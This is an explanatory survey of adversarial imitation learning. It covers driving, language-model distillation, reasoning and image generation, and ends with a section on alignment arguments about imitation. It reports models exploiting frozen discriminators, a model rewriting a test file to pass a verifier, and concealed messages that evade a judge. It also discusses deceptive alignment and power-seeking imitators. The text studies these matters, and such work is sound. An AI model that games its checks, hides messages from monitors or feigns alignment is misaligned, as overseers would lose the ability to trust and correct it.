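The largest test in driving came from the self-driving car company Waymo. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) used 10 million ten-second recordings of driving in San Francisco, covering more than 100,000 miles. A conventional search planned the route, and the learned policy drove along it.

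Waymo used a model-based version of GAIL. Ordinary GAIL finds actions that raise the discriminator's score by trial and error. Waymo's simulator computed each new position by adding the chosen displacement to the old one, so the training program could calculate how a small change in steering now would alter the discriminator's score several steps later. This makes the updates much less noisy. But because the simulator only adds displacements, the simulated car doesn't obey the limits of a real one, and a separate controller would have to carry out the planned movement.

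The researchers compared cloning, adversarial training and a combination of the two. A segment counted as a success if the car followed its route without a collision or leaving the road. These are percentages of segments:

| Policy | Success | Collision | Off-road | Success, new routes | Collision, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 94.2 | 4.60 | 0.75 | 80.3 | 11.1 |
| Adversarial | 97.5 | 1.20 | 0.77 | 88.1 | 4.8 |
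| Both | 98.2 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 89.7 | 4.4 |
| Recorded expert | 98.6 | 0.05 | 0.26 | | |

Training on both signals at once worked best, as it had in the Playroom, and the advantage over cloning was greatest in difficult traffic. Bronstein and colleagues write that the combined policy reached 99.6% of the expert's success rate, but this figure makes the policy look closer to the expert than it was. The policy collided once every 22 minutes of driving, about 15 times as often as the expert, and the success rates are close partly because the expert strayed from the route more often.

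The last two columns come from harder segments in which Bronstein and colleagues gave the policy a route the expert hadn't taken. On the same segments with the expert's route, the combined policy had succeeded 97.1% of the time. Part of the drop was again due to replayed traffic, so they repeated the test on a busier set of segments, with eight nearby road users in each controlled by *Symphony*, Waymo's simulated traffic agents, which were also trained with a combination of adversarial training and cloning. Letting these agents react cut the combined policy's collisions by about half, from 14.1% to 7.3%, and raised its success rate from 78.1% to 85.7%. A 7.3% collision rate is still far too high for a real car.

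Nothing in particular about a discriminator's training makes it treat a crash as worse than any other departure from the expert's behaviour. Once crashes are rare, detecting them does little to improve its overall accuracy. Bronstein and colleagues left collisions out of the training objective so that they could use them as an independent test. They expected further progress to require reinforcement learning with explicit rewards or constraints for safety, and said any practical planner would need such constraints anyway. They hadn't yet tried the policy on a real vehicle, and thought it would probably be used to propose trajectories for another system to check.

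### Why the method suits these problems

Policies for motion and driving can practice a lot in simulation, quickly and safely. AMP's policies needed 100 million to 300 million steps, which at 30 steps a second is 39 to 116 days of continuous movement. Simulating this took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores, and falls did no damage. The simulators were also accurate enough, at least for legged robots, that a trained policy could move to a real machine.

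The discriminators in AMP and in the driving work by Kuefler and by Bronstein received measured quantities that people had chosen, not camera images. When given camera images, GAIL's discriminator had memorised irrelevant blocks on a robot's table. Even in Bronstein's work at Waymo, a perception system first turned the sensor data into the positions of cars, pedestrians and traffic lights.

Choosing these quantities is partly reward design. Kuefler and colleagues included a collision flag that would almost never be set in recordings of ordinary traffic, so their discriminator could detect a crash from that flag alone. When Peng and colleagues removed joint speeds from AMP's features, a character meant to roll learned to hold a pose on the ground. *PMP* (2023) notes that any joint left out of the features gets no guidance on style and moves in whatever way earns the most task reward.

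Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, show how much the choice of features can matter. To train a humanoid to recover from shoves, they replaced AMP's posture features with balance features: the motion of the center of mass, the body's momentum, and ground contact forces. Compared with AMP, their policy withstood a 16.7% stronger shove at the same 80% success rate and recovered in about half the time.

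Driving needs more demonstrations than humanoid or legged motion, because a driving policy has to learn from them what to do as well as how to do it. Waymo had millions of recordings. AMP can learn from a clip of a second or two when the movement is repetitive or a task reward specifies the goal. It also doesn't need the expert's actions, so the clip can show an actor, a dog or an animator's drawing of a dinosaur. Lee and colleagues computed their reference movements instead of recording them, using trajectory optimisation, which searches for a motion that satisfies the equations of physics.

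## Language and image generators trained against a discriminator

Simulated walkers and cars can practise easily once someone has built a simulator, but a language model doesn't need one. It writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the next state is the text so far with that token added. The model can answer the same question many times from the same starting point, and a bad answer does no damage. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole answer as a single action, because nothing outside the model's control happens between tokens. This is true of a chatbot answering a question, but not of an agent that browses the web.

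The policy also starts as a pretrained language model, which already writes fluent answers. Some are better than others, so the discriminator can score them differently. The Playroom's untrained policy, by contrast, learned nothing from the discriminator's reward.

The discriminator can also start from a pretrained model. The Atari discriminators had to learn visual features from a few recordings, and often memorised the recordings instead. A discriminator pretrained on text already has language features, so it only has to learn what distinguishes the expert's answers from the policy's.

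*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes how Sun and van der Schaar had earlier applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models, training a classifier from demonstrations and using it to pick the best of several answers. Sun and van der Schaar didn't explore stable training of the classifier and the policy against each other, but two methods from November 2025 did.

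### GAD: imitating a chatbot from its answers

*Distillation* trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher's owner sells access only to its answers, the student can't learn from the teacher's output probabilities, so it is usually trained to clone the answers by supervised learning. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a discriminator in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* and called the result generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Their main teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat.

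1. Collect the teacher's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.
2. Warm up both networks with one pass through this data. The student clones the teacher's answers. The discriminator, a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole answer a single score $D$, learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
3. Have the student write eight answers to each prompt and score them with the discriminator. Each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the average of the eight, divided by their standard deviation. A reinforcement learning step makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.
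4. Pair each of the eight answers, $y_S$, with the teacher's answer to the same prompt, $y_T$. Adjust the discriminator to reduce $-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.

Steps 3 and 4 alternate for two more passes through the data. The loss in step 4 is 0.69 when the two answers score the same and 0.13 when the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the discriminator doesn't have to put easy and difficult prompts on a common scale.

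The students were open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. For the main evaluation, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 500 test prompts. It then graded its own answer and the student's out of 10. The score is the student's grade as a percentage of the two grades' sum, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. On this scale, GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, with answers averaging 329 tokens.

| Student | Before | Cloning | GAD | Tokens per answer, before | Tokens per answer, GAD |
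|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 395 |

Chi and colleagues call the largest student comparable to its teacher, since it scored 52.1 and the teacher scored 51.7. But the student had already scored 50.0 before distillation, so the gap was small from the start. If GPT-4o grades its own answers 8 out of 10, these scores correspond to grades of about 8.0 for the student before distillation, 8.7 after it, and 8.6 for the teacher.

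The evidence that GAD beats cloning is stronger than the evidence that it matches GPT-5-Chat. GAD scored higher than cloning with every student on this test set and on three others from different sources. Human annotators also preferred GAD's answers to those of the original or cloned student more than half the time in almost all comparisons. The annotators didn't compare GAD's answers with GPT-5-Chat's, so the claim of parity rests on GPT-4o's scores alone.

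GPT-4o may also have given longer answers higher scores. It was instructed to consider the level of detail, and the distilled 14-billion-parameter student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's. On the main test set, all five students' answers grew longer, although Chi and colleagues say that GAD preserves the student's original answer lengths. For each model, they reported the saved version with the best GPT-4o score among those whose answers weren't too long. This favours versions that match GPT-4o's preferences, though they did the same for cloning.

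The student trained by cloning shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, but it scored lower. Similarly, training with a discriminator made the Playroom agents worse at predicting people's actions but better at the tasks.

Both networks needed the warm-up. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.7 without its own warm-up and 49.0, slightly below cloning, without the discriminator's. So adversarial training after cloning, which had mostly failed on simulated bodies, can work if the discriminator is warmed up too, as one would expect from Xu and colleagues' account of the untrained reward. Training the 3-billion-parameter student against a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

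Chi and colleagues also tested whether a fixed discriminator would be enough. They cloned the teacher for one pass, trained a discriminator against the resulting student for two passes, froze it, and then trained the student on its score. After about 300 steps the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept training, this didn't happen even after thousands of steps. As with walking styles, the discriminator's reward for text is local.

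### RARO: learning to reason from finished answers

Language models get better at mathematics when they write out their reasoning before answering. Developers usually train this skill with reinforcement learning, using a program called a *verifier* to check the answers. Many tasks have good example answers but no verifier. Cloning the examples doesn't teach the reasoning, because they contain only the finished answers. Cai and colleagues propose relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization (RARO) for such tasks. The policy reasons and then answers. A *critic*, a language model that also reasons before giving its verdict, judges only the answer.

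In the first design, the critic read one answer and labelled it "expert" or "policy", and the policy earned 1 for "expert" and 0 otherwise. This reward stops being informative as the policy approaches the expert. GAIL's discriminator would then output one half for every answer, which is at least a steady reward. A critic that has to pick a label can only guess, so equally good answers earn 1 or 0 at random, and training reinforces whichever ones earned 1. The critic's task is also harder because it has nothing to compare the answer with.

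RARO's critic therefore reads the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, without knowing which is which, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. On the mathematical tasks the rewards were:

| Verdict | Critic earns | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

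A critic that picks the correct answer with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $p$, so declaring a tie gives it a higher reward whenever $p$ is below 0.55. When the answers are indistinguishable, the policy then receives 0.6 every time, so no answer is reinforced over another by chance.

One network serves as both the policy and the critic. Half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of past answers. Otherwise, the policy learns a way to fool the critic, drops it when the critic learns to detect it, and returns to it once the critic can no longer do so. Without the store, the critic's rewards fluctuated wildly after about 300 steps, and it ended up rating every pair a tie.

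Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24; on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems; and on poetry. GPT-5 supplied the Countdown solutions, and people wrote the example poems. The figures show the percentage of correct answers or, for poetry, the percentage of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the human one.

| Task and model size | Before | Cloning | RARO | Training with a verifier |
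|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

The mathematical results are the best evidence that a discriminator can teach a language model more than style, because they don't depend on a judge's preferences. Unlike the cloned policy, the adversarially trained policy tried one combination after another on Countdown and noted whether each result was too high or too low.

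RARO still relied on an answer key for DeepMath, however, because the demonstrations were the correct final answers, which a verifier would also compare against. The critic had to learn to make that comparison, and it probably made it loosely, since it came to declare ties about 70% of the time while the 1.5-billion-parameter policy was right on only 41% of test problems. Poetry has nothing like an answer key, and no person judged the poems.

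Training was also less stable on poetry, where the rewards of the policy and critic oscillated. The critic's reward for a tie, which was 0.5 on poetry, may have contributed. Guessing would earn at least as much on average, so the critic had no incentive to declare a tie when it couldn't tell the difference.

RARO's critic remains useful after training, unlike GAIL's discriminator, which ideally ends up unable to tell the policy's behavior from the expert's. When the 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 58% to 68%. The tournament made no difference for poems at that model size.

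### Remembering the student's old answers

GAD's discriminator trains only on the current student's answers, so it can stop detecting mistakes the student made earlier, as RARO's critic did. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) replaces half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons. The student still trains only on its new answers.

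They prove that the ideal score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$D^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's probability of giving that answer, $q$ is its frequency among the student answers in the discriminator's training data, and $c(x)$ is the same for all answers to the prompt. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B otherwise, while the current student gives A 20% of the time. A then scores 2.77 higher than B. If the pool contains A and B equally often, the mixture contains 35% A, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. The reward favours the same answer but reacts less to one version of the student. The cost is a small bias. If the student has reached 80% while the pool still contains 60% A, A keeps an advantage of 0.54, which pushes the student past the teacher.

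Persistent negatives improved on GAD in all 24 combinations of two students, three automatic judges and four test sets. The average scores for the 7-billion Qwen student were:

| Judge | Before | Cloning | GAD | GAD with persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |

The table is also a check on GAD, because Ma and colleagues retrained it instead of copying the published scores. GAD's lead over cloning was 1.9 points according to one judge and 0.1 according to another, so whether the discriminator helped this student depends on the judge. With a Llama student, the lead was between 1.1 and 2.4 points.

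In one GAD run, the discriminator correctly distinguished the teacher's answer from the student's 89% of the time on average. It would have been right only 50% of the time if the student had matched the teacher perfectly, so the student was still far from doing so, even if judges gave the two similar grades.

### Doing without the discriminator

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, argue that most of GAD's machinery is unnecessary when the teacher is far better than the student. Their method has the original student answer every prompt once, before training. After a short warm-up by cloning, it treats the teacher's answer $y^+$ as preferred and the student's old answer $y^-$ as rejected, and minimises

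$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y^+)-g(y^-)]\big),\qquad g(y)=\log q_\theta(y\mid x)-\log q_w(y\mid x).$$

Here $q_w$ is the student just after the warm-up and $q_\theta$ is the student in training, so $g(y)$ measures how much more likely answer $y$ has become since the warm-up. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to that change. This method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The student learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate, without having to generate new answers during training.

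Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on eight H100 processors took about 4 hours with SODA and 40 hours with GAD, and SODA used 27% less memory. SODA equalled or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average. The savings are convincing, but the scores are less so, because Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from the original paper and again used GPT-4o as the judge. They also give no score for a 14-billion-parameter student, the size at which GAD had matched the teacher. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 51.8, above GPT-5-Chat's 51.7. It seems more likely that the measure stops distinguishing models at this level than that an 8-billion-parameter model had caught up with GPT-5-Chat.

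When Chen and colleagues replaced the rejected answers partway through DPO training with new ones from the improved student, the scores fell. This is weaker evidence against fresh feedback from a discriminator that is updated as the student improves than against refreshing the pairs in DPO. DPO always treats the student's answer as the worse one, which becomes less true as the student improves, while a discriminator can give a good new answer a high score.

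Training on preference pairs also worked poorly for mathematics. Cai and colleagues tried three rounds of DPO with the expert's answers as the preferred ones, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored at most 36.9% on DeepMath, down from 44.2% before training. The demonstrations contained no reasoning, so both cloning and DPO may have taught the model to answer without working the problem out. SODA's success on chat therefore doesn't show that a discriminator is unnecessary for reasoning.

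### Self-play as imitation

Li and colleagues argue that some methods without an explicit discriminator are still adversarial imitation. Their main example is *self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN). In each round, the model answers a set of prompts and is then trained to make the demonstrated answers more likely relative to its own.

The argument starts from a game in which one player chooses a reward $r$ that separates expert answers from the model's, and the other chooses a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the last round's policy $\pi_k$. The best policy for a given reward has a simple form, $\pi\propto\pi_k\,e^{r/\beta}$. Rearranged, up to a constant for each prompt, this is

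$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}.$$

Choosing a policy is therefore the same as choosing a reward, and one network can represent both, as $Q$ did in IQ-Learn. Putting this reward into the discriminator's loss gives SPIN's objective.

On this reading, SODA plays the adversarial game for only one round. Its loss has the same form as SPIN's, with the original student's answers as the rejected ones. The equivalence assumes that the policy player finds its exact best response in every round, which gradient steps on a network only approximate. The convergence theorem applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, not to the last one, which is the one people use.

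Li and colleagues used the analysis to design SPIF, a variant with a chi-squared penalty that keeps the reward bounded. They trained three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 demonstrations and tested them on four question-answering benchmarks scored with answer keys rather than by a language model. After three rounds, SPIF's average was only 0.7 to 1.8 points above cloning's, and SPIN's was within 0.2 points of cloning's.

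### A discriminator alongside a verifier

A verifier can tell whether an answer is correct but not whether it is any good to read or use. A model that has to repair a faulty program may rewrite the whole thing, which passes the tests but leaves the programmer with unfamiliar code. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined the two signals in a method called VARL, which multiplies them:

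$$R=\mathbf 1[\text{the verifier accepts the answer}]\times D(\text{answer}).$$

A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks, and a correct answer earns more if the discriminator takes it for a demonstration.

On 22,000 repairs of faulty programs, VARL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as the verifier alone did, while keeping its edits close in size to human ones. The discriminator alone produced small edits but didn't improve accuracy. The size of an edit is easy to see, but judging whether a program works can take as much skill as writing it. RARO's critic had improved accuracy, but it could reason and was shown the expert's answer, whereas VARL's discriminator scored one program at a time.

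For short stories, the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human one, and a different model, GPT-5.5, did the final judging. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix of tones and styles.

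Damani and colleagues gave the story discriminator only summaries of plot, style and tone. When they gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length, a spurious feature, and the policy's stories grew and shrank as the policy adapted to the discriminator. Choosing what goes into the summary is again partly reward design.

In the last experiment, the model could cheat the verifier. It had to return its solution to a number puzzle along with the file that tested it, so it could pass by rewriting the test. Trained with the verifier alone, the 3-billion-parameter model soon cheated almost every time, and penalties for straying from the cloned policy still left the rate above 96%. With the discriminator added, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

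The result depended on the demonstrations and on cheating being visible in the output. Another model had written the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them, so an exact imitator would also have cheated 10% of the time. If a policy cheated in 1% of its answers, an ideal discriminator would score cheating answers at $0.1/(0.1+0.01)=0.91$ and honest ones at 0.48, which would encourage more cheating. This didn't happen, perhaps because the real discriminator was imperfect or because the policy by then cheated too rarely to discover the higher reward. Damani and colleagues don't claim that the method will always prevent such exploits.

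### Image generators

A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values, far more than any input to the robots' discriminators. But spurious features are less of a problem for image generators than for robots, because the generator controls every pixel.

*FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied adversarial imitation to FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator that uses flow matching. The demonstrations were 13,000 images from a Google model, one per prompt. The generator was first trained on them by behavioral cloning. The main discriminator, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, took both the image and the prompt as input, so it could also assess whether they matched.

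They trained the generator in two ways. FAIL-PG uses the discriminator's score as a reward, as GAIL does. FAIL-PD calculates how each small change to the image would alter the score and passes that information back into the generator, much as Waymo did through its driving simulator. On UniGen-Bench, which measures how well images follow their prompts, the original model scored 51.8. After 400 steps, cloning scored 58.2, FAIL-PD 62.2 and FAIL-PG 64.8. FAIL-PG collapsed after about 450 steps, while FAIL-PD was still improving on a different measure of quality at 2,000 steps.

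A reward model trained on the same images and then frozen did worse. Its scores for the generator's images kept rising during training, but the benchmark score peaked at 59.8 after 50 steps and fell to 58.0 by step 400. As with GAD, the generator had learned to exploit a frozen discriminator.

With the usual sampling settings, FAIL-PD raised the model's score from 61.3 to 73.7. Some of the training prompts came from the benchmark's training set, which may have helped. On DPG-Bench, another test of following prompts, the gain was smaller, from 83.8 to 87.3.

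Writing legible words inside images remained the largest weakness. FAIL-PD raised the score for this from 32 to 53, but the leading open model, Qwen-Image, scored 76. Ma and colleagues conclude that adversarial imitation can refine what a generator learned in pretraining but can't supply a skill it lacks. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, although they didn't test whether using more than 13,000 demonstrations would close it.

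## Adversarial imitation as a proposal for safe AI

Most of the researchers behind these experiments turned to demonstrations because a good reward is hard to write. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users intend, turned to them because a capable system that maximises a slightly wrong reward may find a harmful way to do so that nobody foresaw. A system that only does what a trusted person would do in its place ought to avoid this.

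The alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined the idea on his AI control blog around the start of 2016, in posts that are also on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In *Against mimicry*, he calls such a system a copycat. He writes that you can be confident it won't hatch an elaborate plan to take over the world, unless you would do that yourself. He still thought the approach was seriously flawed, because a machine usually can't copy a person exactly. His next post proposed a repair that used a discriminator.

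### Arthur, Eva and Hugh

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game with three players. Hugh is a person who can do some task, such as writing a clear explanation. Arthur is an AI system that attempts the same task. Eva, another AI system, tries to classify each output as Hugh's or Arthur's. Training rewards Arthur only for making Eva mistake its output for Hugh's.

Arthur is the generator in a generative adversarial network and Eva is the discriminator. The new element is that Hugh adapts too, trying to make his work look like Arthur's while always completing the task.

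Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophe, an action that leads to one is strong evidence that it came from Arthur, and Arthur scores badly for it. Nobody has to list the catastrophes in advance. Christiano adds that the training never rewards an effect on the outside world, since only Hugh decides what to aim for.

Once trained, Arthur would mostly act alone. Occasionally, at random or when another program flags a possible error, the system would pause before carrying out Arthur's action. Hugh, who hasn't seen that action, would produce his own, and Eva would guess which action was Arthur's. Arthur would receive a reward of 1 if Eva is wrong and −1 if she is right. Operators could also block any action that Eva attributes to Arthur.

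GAIL differs from this game in a way that matters for safety. Arthur's payoff covers a single decision, whereas GAIL trains its policy to maximise the discriminator's reward over many later steps, so the policy has an incentive to influence what happens next. This is how it learns to recover from mistakes, but it may also be how Peng and colleagues' character learned to shuffle forward instead of attempting a front-flip.

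The safety argument also requires Eva to keep recognising catastrophes. GAIL's discriminator trains on the current policy's behaviour, so it can lose the ability to detect something the policy has stopped doing. Christiano anticipated this problem in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. Eva and Arthur could cycle forever if Eva trained only against Arthur's latest strategy, so he suggested training Eva against every strategy Arthur has used. Recent language-model methods that store old answers do roughly this. But the stored answers can't include a catastrophe Arthur has never attempted, so whether Eva would recognise one depends on how well Eva generalises.

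Eva's verdict also would not depend on how much harm an action does. A catastrophe would count only as a departure from human behaviour, as crashes did in the driving tests.

### A classifier instead of the true reward

Christiano also compared his game with Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's apprenticeship learning. Hugh corresponds to the expert, Arthur to the reinforcement learning step, and Eva to the step that chooses the feature weights. Abbeel and Ng call the weighted sum of features a reward function but stress that it need not be the reward anyone cares about. Christiano prefers the less loaded word "classifier".

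The difference is attractive for safety because nobody has to infer what people ultimately value, which demonstrations can't determine anyway. A classifier that separates Hugh's work from Arthur's is enough. However, the classifier is still a target for optimisation, and Chi and colleagues' chatbot exploited a frozen discriminator just as it might have exploited a faulty reward.

### When the best imitation is to fail

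Christiano illustrates his main objection to plain mimicry with an example about stacking blocks. A person stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds on 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural measures, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time.

The robot also scores better by failing than by stacking slowly under GAIL's own measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Averaging its two terms, the divergence is 0.69, the highest possible value, if the robot always stacks slowly, and 0.59 if it always fails. A perfect discriminator gives slow stacking a reward of zero, because no person takes 10 seconds, but gives collapsing piles a small reward. The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, even though the person never does.

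Something similar can happen in a video game where people sometimes collect a star and the learner can't. Eva may learn that any player with a star is human. The learner then keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, although it could have matched the human score without them.

The remedy is for Hugh to behave in ways that Arthur can match. If he stacks the blocks in 10 seconds, or stops collecting stars, Eva has to find some other difference. Christiano says that the scheme can then teach whatever lies in the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. It fails if Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into two groups such that Arthur can't learn any in the first and Hugh can't learn any in the second. The intersection may be much weaker than either player. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, it includes no way of moving.

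Hugh also has to understand which differences let Eva tell him from Arthur. With weighted features he might read these off the coefficients, but with a neural network he would need explanations from Eva, a lot of trial and error, or AI assistants that help him produce Arthur-like behaviour. GAIL and the successors described so far train on fixed recordings, so their results don't test this half of the proposal. An easier fix is to hide timing information from the discriminator, but that means deciding in advance that speed doesn't matter, which is again partly reward design.

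### Differences the judge can't detect

An imitator trained against a discriminator learns to match the demonstrator only where the discriminator can detect a difference. Taylor and colleagues (2016), in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider a system that answers questions as a particular person would. If the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, training will make the system's answers grammatical but won't make them correct.

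Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares adversarial training with what it calls *retrodiction*, where the imitator is scored on the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Behavioural cloning with log loss is a familiar example of retrodiction.

The adversarial method makes some failures obvious. If people always solve a Sudoku and the imitator can't, the discriminator can tell them apart by checking the grid. You can't tell from a log-probability whether a better imitator was possible. But near-chance discriminator accuracy doesn't prove that the imitation is good, as the Klask policy showed.

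Adversarial training also lets the imitator use the same procedure as the person. Suppose people answer a request for a hard-to-factor number by choosing two large primes and multiplying them. An adversarial imitator can do the same. Some retrodiction methods require the imitator to show that its procedure could have produced the person's number, which means finding the two primes, and this is far harder than multiplying them. Taylor and colleagues point out that variational autoencoders, a method of this kind, can imitate efficiently only with procedures that are as easy to run backwards as forwards.

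The same example shows the drawback. A discriminator that can't factor the number can't distinguish a product of two large primes from a product of three, so training won't teach the imitator to use two. Taylor and colleagues give a more worrying case, in which a system draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in the last bits of the pixel values. Without the key, those bits look as random as they do in an ordinary picture, so even a more intelligent judge can't detect the message. Training neither rewards the message nor removes it.

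According to Arbital, retrodiction avoids hidden messages. An imitator that always included one would give a very low probability to people's real pictures, which don't contain it. But the protection is weak if the messages are rare. An imitator that puts a message in 1% of its pictures lowers the log-probability of the real ones by only about 0.01. An ideal discriminator, by contrast, would reject every picture with a message.

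Letting the discriminator inspect the imitator's computation would defeat the purpose of the game, because the inside of a neural network looks nothing like a person and the discriminator would always win. Asking the imitator to justify its output works only for some tasks. It can prove that it has solved a Sudoku, but Arbital's *Informed oversight* observes that there is no short proof that a picture has nothing hidden in it.

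### Does imitating a planner produce a planner?

People plan, so a network that imitates them well may have to plan too. David Krueger, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), argues that this could make imitation dangerous. A flexible network that favours simple explanations should learn an approximation of human planning, but probably not an exact one. A person might plan only a few weeks ahead, or be satisfied with a good enough result, while the network learns to plan without those limits. It might then seek power or resources as a means to its ends. Krueger was unsure how serious this was, noting that small errors might be harmless and that designers could choose networks that are unlikely to plan.

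A capable discriminator would catch at least the crude cases, such as an imitator seizing control of a laboratory by force, because the person clearly wouldn't have done so. Subtler plans are harder to catch, and a discriminator as capable as the imitator may still miss them, because a bad plan can be easier to devise than to detect, as hidden messages show. The discriminator's only input is also behaviour, so a policy that plans without limits can look exactly like a person if it hasn't yet had an opportunity to act on its plans.

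In practice discriminators are nowhere near this good, as the tests with robot camera images showed.

### The argument that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend human imitation against the charge that it could cause human extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

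The first premise is weaker than it looks. Nobody has ever had the opportunity to take such control, so the recordings don't show what people would do with it, and some would surely use it to rule over everyone else. The premise about extinction is stronger. The conclusion is therefore narrow and doesn't rule out an imitator that takes power and keeps people alive.

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for danger, including Krueger's. They say that a system clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to tell human planning from optimal planning. Even very thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like first taking over the world to make sure of success. They also argue that the network has to fit all of its data, and that a model in which people act like people most of the time but plan perfectly in a few contexts is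 needlessly complicated.

This reply is convincing for a network that has finished learning. But partway through training, a network might have learned that people plan and not yet how limited their planning is, and for a while it would plan better than they do. This is a greater risk for adversarial imitation than for cloning, because an adversarial imitator acts throughout training, while a cloned policy needn't act until training is over. The risk matters little for a simulated walker, but more for a system connected to the internet.

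Another of the six arguments concerns *deceptive alignment*, in which a planner with its own goal, somewhere in the network, imitates people during training so that training won't alter it, then pursues the goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful function is to pass on that part's output. Something that always passed it on would do just as well, so training should tend to gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. They also doubt that the planner would come to believe it was running on a computer on Earth, with a future after training, since predicting people doesn't require that belief.

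Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that good prediction may need a part of the network that decides what to think about, and that this part might want the world's resources in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter similarly reply that this part only needs to model how its choices affect the calculation it belongs to, which is much simpler than modeling how those choices could affect the planet.

These arguments concern supervised learning, which includes behavioural cloning. They don't automatically extend to GAIL, whose policy learns by reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter distinguish the two, writing that reinforcement learners might understand what people want and still choose whatever earns the most reward. They also observe that the original examples of deceptive alignment involve reinforcement learning without a model of the environment, which is how GAIL trains. So even if imitation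 is a safe target, their defence doesn't cover the training method that adversarial imitation uses. How much this matters depends on whether fooling the discriminator is easier than acting like a person.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that simply keeping a reinforcement learner close to an imitator isn't reliable either. Developers commonly train a language model on a reward, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence penalty for moving away from its original, purely predictive version. If the predictive version gives a bad course of action a probability of 1%, the penalty for always choosing it is only $\log 100\approx4.6$, which a large enough reward outweighs.

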